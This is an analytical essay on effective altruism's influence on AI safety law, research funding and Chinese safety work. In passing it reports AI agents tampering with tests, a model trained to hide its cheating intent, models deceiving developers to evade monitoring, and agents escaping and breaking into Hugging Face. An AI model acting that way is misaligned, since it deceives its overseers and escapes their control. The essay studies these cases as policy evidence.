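- Encode Justice is a youth group that Sneha Revanur started as a teenager in 2020 to oppose the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system.
- Economic Security California Action is a progressive group whose parent organisation campaigned for a guaranteed income. Chris Hughes, who like Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, helped to start the parent organisation.

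Only the first clearly came out of EA. The third contributed a plan for public computing power, and Astral Codex Ten suggests somebody made a deal to combine the two wish lists. Lobbying groups like these generally don't have to name their donors, so it is hard to know how much EA money paid for the campaign.

The bill also had supporters with other motives. The Hollywood actors' union backed it in a letter that seemed to be mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to support it after legislators made changes it had asked for. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

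Newsom then appointed an expert group, and Wiener tried to put its report into law with SB 53. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. One of its founders, Nick Beckstead, used to run FTX's charitable fund, so the sponsors still included a group with EA ties.

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53 with the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By a rough count, about a third of them have EA or rationalist ties, including Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. The rest include two large labour organisations, the University of California, and groups that campaign on privacy or children's safety. To reduce opposition from business, legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and cut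 the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Support for frontier AI safety laws has since widened. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House unanimously, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026). OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, backed the bill along with Anthropic, while trade groups criticised it (Particle News, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*). The Daily Herald reported that its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to the safeguards that governments had introduced for cars, electricity and air travel, an argument that can persuade people who have never read Bostrom.

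Europe's AI law originated more independently of effective altruism. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, mainly for uses such as hiring and lending. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, after lobbying by the Future of Life Institute and others. The release of ChatGPT made the matter urgent. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice included Markus Anderljung of the EA-funded Centre for the Governance of AI, but also academics and a former member of the European Parliament.

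The content of these laws depends more on EA than the votes to pass them did. Legislators without EA ties voted for the rules, but most of the rules were already company practices, which largely followed the pattern that METR and Anthropic had set in 2023. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments. Anthropic likewise told the legislature that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without a law companies might do less under competitive pressure.

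Without EA, California would still have passed laws on AI. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Parents and child-safety campaigners had pushed for such rules. But none of the non-EA groups behind SB 53 had focused mainly on the risk of models evading human control. A law explicitly addressing that risk would probably not have passed until the incidents of 2026.

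### What nobody else was asking for

Sorting safety work by who demands it gives three groups:

| Source of demand | Safety work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The market | Following instructions, inventing fewer facts, resisting hijackers, protecting customers' data, avoiding scandals | Customers reward only what they can notice |
| The law | Published frameworks, catastrophic-risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, audits | Companies mostly choose their own standards |
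| Neither, clearly, before 2025 | Research on deception and sabotage, controlling models that may be hostile, supervising systems smarter than people | Depends on staff and donors who already care |

Tests of whether a model would help someone with biological weapons fall between the first two groups. Few customers ask for them, but a company would suffer badly if its chatbot helped a terrorist, and the law now requires large developers to explain how they assess the risk.

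The law has also started to cover the last group. Under SB 53, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, that counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. New York's law has the same clause. Both laws exclude deception that the developer's own tests were designed to provoke, and require large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

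Neither California's law nor Illinois's requires a company to look very hard for safety problems. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A company that studies deception in its models closely will have more to report, and will look worse, than one that hardly studies it. An auditor in Illinois may narrow that gap, but mainly by checking whether the company did what it promised in its own framework.

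### Have misbehaving agents created a market for this research?

There is a good argument that the last group is profitable. Agents now do real work, and customers can see some of the misbehaviour that safety researchers used to only predict. An agent that tampers with test results or deletes a colleague's file is a bad product. Developers also use their own agents for research, and a dishonest one could ruin months of it. On this view, research on deception has become ordinary quality control, and companies would now pay for it even if no effective altruist had ever joined them.

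This is partly right, and it is truer of common cheating than of rare deception. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a customer who uses it 1,000 times will almost certainly come across the cheating, probably about ten times. If an agent sabotages one run in a million, the same customer has a 0.1% chance of seeing it even once, and would probably mistake it for a bug. Across a billion runs, the sabotage would still happen about 1,000 times.

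The market can also reward a fix that hides a problem without solving it. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, with enough of this training it still cheated but hid its intention. A customer reading the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was solved. Discovering that it wasn't required someone who wanted to know more than whether complaints had stopped.

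Escaped AI agents also don't always harm the developer's customers. OpenAI's escaped agents harmed Hugging Face, which was not a customer that could take its business elsewhere. The incident did give OpenAI reasons to respond, because it brought investigators and bad publicity, but that pressure came more from the government and the press than from the risk of losing sales.

Buyers don't seem to have punished cheating much so far, since xAI and Google both sell models that cheated in about half or more of Gray Swan's test runs. But those results are only days old, and few customers could have compared the models before. If the objection is right, both companies should now have a strong commercial reason to make their next versions cheat far less. If they also began to publish research on deception that their customers could not have detected, that would be even better evidence.

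## Did leading scientists come to fear AI catastrophe without effective altruism?

Customers and courts gave companies little reason to look for deceptive models, but scientists might have given them one. Several of the most eminent scientists came to fear AI catastrophe largely without effective altruism, and the basic warning is more than 70 years old. Their practical work on the problem is less independent of the movement, because much of the early money came from donors with EA ties.

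### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture, Turing (1951) argued that a computer with enough storage and the right program could imitate any calculating machine. If the brain is such a machine, a computer could imitate it too, and might then think better than people do. Turing imagined people keeping such machines in check "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought humanity would still feel humbled. He called the danger remote, but likely to arrive within a thousand years if it came at all. In another talk from around then, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

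Turing did not explain how things would go wrong, but the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) did in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. A checkers program that learned from past games could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and the programmer no longer fully understood its tactics. Such machines also work faster than people, who might realize too late that they should have switched one off. Wiener therefore argued that the goal has to be right from the start. He imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival, because the scoring rules left survival out. The article described much of what researchers now call the alignment problem, 40 years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute.

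I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was more hopeful. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) said that machines designing better machines could bring about either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which described an intelligence explosion, opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

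None of these warnings led to a lasting research programme. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that people read Good, agree with him and "just go back to work".

### Stuart Russell

Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, whose first edition, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell recalled that he could already see a problem in building something smarter than yourself, but did not yet understand exactly why people would fail to keep control. He compared the problem to gorillas' ancestors producing humans. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of his colleagues weren't interested.

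His own answer began in the early 2010s on the Paris Metro, where he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that it struck him there that AI ought to improve the quality of human experience but doesn't know what that is. He later concluded that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. An uncertain machine can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do harm.

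Russell already knew some rationalist writing, although the Metro story sounds like an independent discovery. The 2009 edition of his textbook discusses Yudkowsky's ideas about Friendly AI. By February 2014 he was advising a Cambridge centre on existential risk that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, and was discussing Bostrom's example of a machine told to make paperclips. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called the argument about misaligned values the most convincing and used the paperclip example to explain it.

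So Russell was worried long before he could have met an effective altruist, though rationalists and Bostrom probably helped him say what the danger was. He could also have found the argument in an article by Wiener that he calls inspiring, but he doesn't say when he first read it.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton left Google in spring 2023 so he could speak freely. He said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had previously worried about autonomous weapons and fake news, but had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" (The Spectator, *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*).

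The reasons Hinton gave came mostly from his own field. One of Google's language models could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. He had also been trying to design computers that learn more like brains, and decided that ordinary digital computers have a huge advantage. A thousand copies of a network can each study different data, then average the changes to their connections, so every copy gains from what the others learned. A network with a trillion connections can share about a trillion numbers this way, whereas people share knowledge in sentences, which Hinton estimated carry about 100 bits each.

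Hinton had encountered the older arguments years earlier. At a meeting in 2015, Bostrom asked him why he continued research that he expected governments to abuse, and Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", according to a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. An essay in the London Review of Books interpreted his reply as a mild rebuke, suggesting that society shouldn't rely on fallible individuals to protect it.

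Bengio also took years to act on arguments he already knew. In January 2015 he and Hinton both signed an open letter, drafted by Russell, that called for research to make AI safe and beneficial. In 2019 Bengio endorsed Russell's book *Human Compatible* on its cover as essential reading. But he still thought human-level AI was a long way off until ChatGPT changed his mind. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. He has also given a personal reason, that he began to think about the world his grandson would live in.

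Hinton and Bengio would probably have become alarmed in 2023 even if EA had never existed, because the arguments had been available to them for eight years and it was only when the models improved that they became alarmed. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, saw the same progress and still dismisses the danger.

### Who paid when they acted?

Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that the field needed a technical framework, and suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to start one. He thought funding from the National Science Foundation or DARPA was conceivable but unlikely until the field had that framework. One of his two interviewers was Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving.

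Two years later, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. This is about $1.1 million a year, or 56% to 74% of what Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, called the grant the centre's primary funding. Good Ventures lists later grants of $200,000 in 2019 and $11,955,246 in 2021, which bring the total to about $17.7 million.

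Russell had other money, including about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, and $280,000 from DARPA. But most of it was already committed. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other likely donor. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which could have replaced most of Open Philanthropy's annual funding, but competition for those grants was fierce. Without Open Philanthropy, he would certainly have kept working on the problem, but the centre might have started later or not at all.

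Other academics also wanted funding. About 300 research groups applied within a few months for a share of Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, and 37 got grants. Some applicants may have cared more about the money than the danger, but the number of applications suggests that more groups were interested in the work than could get funding for it.

Bengio had more options by the time he started LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025. It is developing an AI that predicts the consequences of actions but has no goals of its own, and that could block an agent's action if harm seemed too likely. LawZero began with about $30 million and named these donors:

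- Open Philanthropy
- Jaan Tallinn
- the Future of Life Institute
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many rich people give, so its name does not reveal whose money it was.

Three of the five have EA or rationalist ties, at least in the loose sense. The list gave no amounts, so it doesn't show how much of the $30 million came from those three. By then Canada had promised C$50 million for a national AI safety institute, and Britain had asked Bengio to lead a government-funded international scientific report on AI safety. He could probably have started something similar without EA donors, though perhaps not as quickly.

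### The 2023 statement on extinction

Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign the best-known warning about AI, the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The EA-funded Center for AI Safety wrote to potential signatories and published the statement. More than 350 people signed at first. Some, such as Dustin Moskovitz, had clear EA ties, but most of the famous signatories, including Bill Gates, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had none.

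EA money funded the statement's organisers, but it did not produce the signatories' beliefs. The organisers still affected what the public heard. They kept the statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the causes and the remedies could all sign it. A letter from that April suggests what scientists might have published on their own. In it, nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, warned about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs, but did not mention extinction.

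The AAAI had already convened a panel on the longer-term danger of AI in the late 2000s. According to Russell, the panel decided that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. He was angrier about a Stanford project that the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz set up to study AI over 100 years. By his account, its 2016 report denied that human-level AI was possible and suggested that talking about risks might prevent research on them. These scientists had the status and money to start a research programme on loss of control but saw no need for one.

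### What do other AI researchers think?

Famous scientists may be unusual, so surveys of ordinary researchers are a useful check. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reached people who had published at six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them answered, about 15% of those invited. The researchers who ran it, at an organisation called AI Impacts, have rationalist and EA ties. They gave different respondents different versions of the question about catastrophe:

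| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version describes only one way the first could happen, so its probability can't be higher. Its median answer was still twice as high, presumably because mentioning a loss of control made the outcome easier to imagine. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable. People worried about the subject may also have been more likely to reply, although the survey offered payment partly to avoid this.

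Still, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. In a similar survey in 2016, when the field was tiny, 48% did, so concern among researchers was already fairly common before ChatGPT.

In a smaller survey from 2025, 111 AI experts reported how well they knew the ideas behind the warnings. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources. That argument is central to the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Many of the experts had evidently become concerned without studying rationalist theory, though they may have absorbed some of it from the news.

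### Chinese scientists

China provides a harder test because it has so few effective altruists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, said in July 2024 that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist. Three other senior scientists are the subject of a 2026 essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself. He was hopeful but unsure whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause.

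Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, came to worry about AI because neural networks are unreliable. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines rivalled humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". At the time he was thinking mainly of deepfakes and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. He has since warned about superintelligence too. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

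Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that AI safety should improve as fast as capability.

These men were probably not trying to reassure foreigners, since most of the essay's sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to Chinese audiences. They may still partly want to look farsighted.

These scientists also had contact with Western ideas. Yao taught in the United States for decades, Zhou worked for IBM there for more than ten years, and Zhang spent two years at the University of Illinois. Huang ended his 2015 article with a quotation from Turing. Zhou introduced his 45-degree line soon after METR published a similar graph. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has been available in Chinese since 2015, and Chinese writers on the subject often cite it. Their example shows that concern can take hold without an EA community, but it doesn't show that the concern would have taken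 the same form without Western books.

They seem to have missed out on debate. The essay's author finds Huang's 2021 paper muddled. For example, the paper proposes giving AI a human-like consciousness in one place, but elsewhere treats consciousness as what would let AI escape control. The author suspects such views have not faced the kind of tough debate found on LessWrong.

Comparing Huang and Zhou helps test the third premise, that nothing except EA would have produced the West's safety work. Both have led large state-backed institutes and called for more work on safety. Zhou's laboratory does some of the most substantial safety research in China, while Huang's does little. EA can't easily explain the difference. Neither can their levels of concern, since Huang was writing about superintelligence years before Zhou said much in public about safety. Concern leads to safety research only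 if someone decides to hire the researchers and pay for the tests. In the West before 2023, mostly EA donors and a few company founders made that decision, although many other scientists were already worried.

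## What followed when effective altruist organisations worked with Chinese researchers?

Chinese research on frontier safety grew after effective altruists began working with Chinese scientists, but most of the visible growth was in universities and state laboratories. If a lack of effective altruists explains why Chinese companies do little about catastrophic risk, contact with them should have led those companies to do more. Many companies signed promises, but few have published test results that would show whether they kept them.

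### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, called Anyuan in Chinese, in Beijing in 2020. He told Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that he started in deep learning at Tsinghua University, then moved to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group with EA funding. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He also spoke at an EA conference that year about cooperation between China and the West. He was still an affiliate of the Centre in May 2024, according to Carnegie Council's podcast interview *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

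These ties make Concordia EA-linked in the loose sense. Knowing who its donors are would help settle whether it is EA-linked in the strict sense, but Concordia doesn't name them in its main account of its finances. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a survey by Concordia's staff, states that no government or political group funds Concordia. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Such clients give Concordia a reason to describe Chinese companies favourably, which matters because much of what outsiders know about Chinese safety research comes from Concordia's counts.

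Concordia's staff sit on national standards committees, advise officials and help labs write safety rules. In June 2023 Concordia co-hosted a day of talks on safety and alignment at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It also ran what it calls China's first fellowship on the subject.

### Dialogues, translations and student groups

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to agree on a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, started them in October 2023. FAR.AI, which had EA-linked funders, organised the first meetings. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk then set up the Safe AI Forum to run them, at first as a project of FAR.AI. The dialogues have taken place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according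 to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from 清华大学智能产业研究院, the Tsinghua institute that Zhang founded.

Translators have worked in both directions. Jeffrey Ding, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, started a newsletter in 2018 that puts Chinese writing on AI into English, and Concordia translates the views of Chinese experts. The Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out before either project began.

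A few EA student groups have met at universities in mainland China and Hong Kong, but nobody seems to have tracked what their members did next.

### What EA donors paid for and avoided

As far as public records show, Western EA donors have mostly funded research about China and meetings with Chinese scientists, and have seldom funded research inside China. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start CSET, a Georgetown policy centre that studies Chinese AI for American policymakers and translates Chinese documents. Astralis is an exception and funds safety work in China.

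Chinese law is one obstacle. Since January 2017, a foreign nonprofit working in China has had to either register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or work through a Chinese partner that reports each temporary activity. Chinese groups may not take money from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither.

Effective altruists also worried about doing harm. In 2018 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours advised against rushing to translate EA into other languages, using China as an example. He argued that a bad first impression would be hard to undo, so it was better to start with conversations among people who knew both cultures than with mass publicity.

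American politics makes grants even riskier. The Beijing Academy, which co-hosted the second dialogue, is now on a US trade blacklist, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research with China, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

China is therefore a weak test of what EA can do. In the West, EA donors paid for hundreds of salaries and fellowships over about ten years. They have not tried anything on that scale in China, so a poor result from a few meetings and one small organisation wouldn't show that large grants would have failed.

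### What came of the contact

| Result | Date | Part played by EA-linked people | Who else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from the dialogues | October 2023 to April 2026 | Helped start | Senior Chinese and Western scientists |
| Safety promises by 17 Chinese developers | December 2024 | Possibly helped | A state think tank, which followed the Seoul text |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Helped indirectly | Tsinghua academics and a former diplomat |
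| Frontier risk framework | July 2025 | Co-wrote | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| More safety papers | from late 2023 | Mostly absent | University researchers |

At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving its makers. They also wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and governance. Zhou and colleagues found that the idea of a minimum share had been almost absent from Chinese debate before then. Several well-known Chinese figures, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, have since backed minimums of 10% to 20%. In London in April 2026, the participants warned that within a year, hackers with limited skills and no state backing could have some of the abilities of a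 national cyber force.

Signing a statement is easy. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Beijing statement, as did Li Hang, the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in a personal capacity. Two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments, so the dialogue may have helped persuade the company to sign. But in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment.

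In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and set up safety teams. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that some of the wording was identical to that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul.

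The Chinese version leaves out the thresholds for intolerable risk, which are the core of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that the government was trying to boost the economy with AI and did not want to look heavy-handed after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

Concordia held a senior advisory post on the alliance's safety committee, so it may have had some influence, but Singer traces the text to the Seoul commitments and the ministry and attributes none of it to Concordia. METR's ideas did reach China indirectly through those commitments, although the Chinese authors dropped the part most influenced by METR. The promises could still matter, because earlier recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

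**The China AI Safety and Development Association.** The association is a network of existing universities and state institutes. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues credit it to a small group of well-connected Chinese experts, including Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They trace its origins in several steps:

1. Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s.
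2. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and joined the first international dialogue.
3. That November, China took part in the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes.
4. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke with a Chinese panel in Beijing, and several panellists liked the idea of a Chinese institute.
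5. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute.
6. The association made its debut at the Paris summit in February 2025.

EA-linked people organised both events in the second step, and Tegmark has ties to the same networks. The events gave Chinese scientists a platform abroad, which probably helped them at home. But Chinese experts led the effort and needed their government's support. Concordia appears only in passing in the study. Guest works at a think tank that grew out of the EA-linked Rethink Priorities, so if the study understates EA's part, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason.

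The association's existence is also weak evidence of more safety work. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year. It did not appear set up to test models, though some of its member institutes do test them. Its website was only in English, and Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions.

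**The Shanghai framework.** The EA link is much more direct here. In July 2025 Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. It sets two thresholds for each risk, a "yellow line" and a "red line". Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model and keep monitoring it. Between the two, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

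The two organisations then helped test more than 20 models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The framework is frontier safety work, though it doesn't bind any company, and EA-linked people helped produce it. How much they added is less clear, since the laboratory was already interested in safety and had published SALAD-Bench, a safety test with more than 200 questions on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological harm. Without Concordia, the laboratory would probably have produced something similar later, perhaps with less knowledge of Western frameworks.

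Zhou and colleagues counted about 6 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety from April to October 2023 and almost 15 a month over the next half year, or about 130 papers in 13 months. They counted only papers on large models or on AI for science, and classified more of them under alignment than under any other topic. Few papers studied the inner workings of large models.

They also found 11 research groups that had at least one senior researcher with three or more such papers. In the later podcast interview, Tse said that about 31 groups had published a few safety papers.

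The rise in safety papers began around the time of the Bletchley summit, but research takes months, so many of the projects must have started before it. ChatGPT is a better explanation for those early papers, since it came out a year before the summit and led researchers everywhere to study large models. The total number of papers on such models was also rising fast, so the rise in safety papers doesn't show that safety took up a larger share of Chinese research. EA-linked people may have influenced some authors through forums and fellowships, but there is little sign that they started the groups.

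### Why did companies do less?

Most of the research groups in Concordia's 2024 survey were in universities. The two company teams it highlighted provide little evidence about Chinese companies in China, because one belonged to Microsoft's research lab in Asia and the other was at ByteDance, whose relevant researchers were in the United States.

The survey also looked at what developers had disclosed about their models. Zhipu and DeepSeek described efforts to make models follow people's intentions, and Zhipu also tried to prevent toxic output, but neither reported tests for frontier risks. A senior executive at Ant Group, the payments company, said that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, a claim outsiders could not check. The industry alliance's own safety test mostly covered content and data. It also checked whether a model demanded rights or showed hostility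 towards humanity, but neither result shows whether a model could escape control.

This pattern partly supports the claim about EA. Concordia and the dialogues mostly reached academics, and academics produced most of the new work. If effective altruists had taken jobs inside DeepSeek or Alibaba, those companies might have done more, as DeepMind did in London. But professors also need to publish, and safety had become a good subject for papers, while a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product is dangerous. Zhipu and ByteDance both had senior people in the dialogues, and Zhipu's later record suggests that contact with senior staff is not enough.

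Another possible reason, which Martin Chorzempa gave Thompson, is that Chinese labs expect to "piggyback" on American alignment and security work. If he is right, Western safety research, including the part that EA donors paid for, gives Chinese companies a reason to do less of their own. The absence of effective altruists in China would then not explain the whole gap between the two countries, because their presence in the West would have contributed to it.

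The expectation is reasonable for methods. DeepSeek could train a model on written principles because Anthropic had published the technique. It is much less reasonable for tests, because someone still has to run a published test on a new model to learn anything about that model. A lab also cannot expect monitoring copied from a Western company's service to work once people download the model and run it on their own computers. Chorzempa was describing how labs see themselves, not a documented decision by any of them.

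Labs may also see little need to prepare for superintelligence. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not superintelligence. Yet some are working towards AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A company with that goal can't copy all its safety work from American labs unless those labs publish how they control such systems.

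### What did the state do?

In 2021, before most of this contact, China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues think officials were then more worried about politically harmful content than about control.

The Bletchley summit made catastrophic risk a subject for diplomacy. Britain invited China despite strong objections at home, and China signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm. Some of the British taskforce's staff had ties to EA, so the summit was not entirely separate from it. But a government could offer Beijing a seat beside other states, which no charity could do.

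Official interest has since grown. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. By September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic researchers made news in China, policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That month China also published a new version of its national AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the group AI Safety Connect, praised it in an interview published by 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*

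An article in the Party journal *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026 went further, warning of a threat to human survival. Its author tied the threat to an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

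The warning is one sentence in a long article on global governance, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author wants AI kept under human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment. The article recommends that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and climate warnings. This could delay cooperation on loss of control.

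The article builds on a speech that Xi Jinping gave in July and does not mention EA, but some of the ideas are familiar. "Intelligence explosion" was I. J. Good's term, and in July a commentary on the journal's website explained loss of control with Bostrom's paperclip machine. The commentary responded to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and cited an estimate of the danger that Geoffrey Hinton gave in Shanghai in 2025. Party writers could have learned all this from a translated book, a famous scientist and the news, without meeting an effective altruist.

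It is too soon to tell whether any of this has changed what companies do. The *Qiushi* article is less than three weeks old, and companies would probably respond more to a binding rule than to an essay.

### Does the EA label do harm in China?

Lao Mein thought so in 2023. Kyle Chan's history of Chinese climate policy, *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), offers indirect support. Chan writes that some Chinese commentators saw Western demands to cut emissions as a plot to slow the country's growth. He thinks attitudes began to change after a four-year study by twelve government agencies, published in 2006, found that warming already threatened China's food supply and ecosystems. He argues by analogy that Chinese policymakers will take AI safety seriously once they see it as their own priority and not as a foreign demand.

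Recent events partly fit that view. In September 2026 China dismissed American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But Chinese officials who resent being lectured by Americans would presumably object just as much to Americans who were not effective altruists, so this is weak evidence about the label itself.

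Some Chinese participants in these debates seem less worried. Tse speaks openly about his time at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and thinks Concordia's mission has a lot in common with FAR.AI's. His background has not kept Concordia off national standards committees. But he describes Concordia as a social enterprise and doesn't advertise it as an EA organisation.

State media have also been willing to discuss ideas from these circles. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, who helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, talked to a *People's Daily* commentator about superintelligence. The headline was "Better slow than sorry", and the introduction mentioned an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence.

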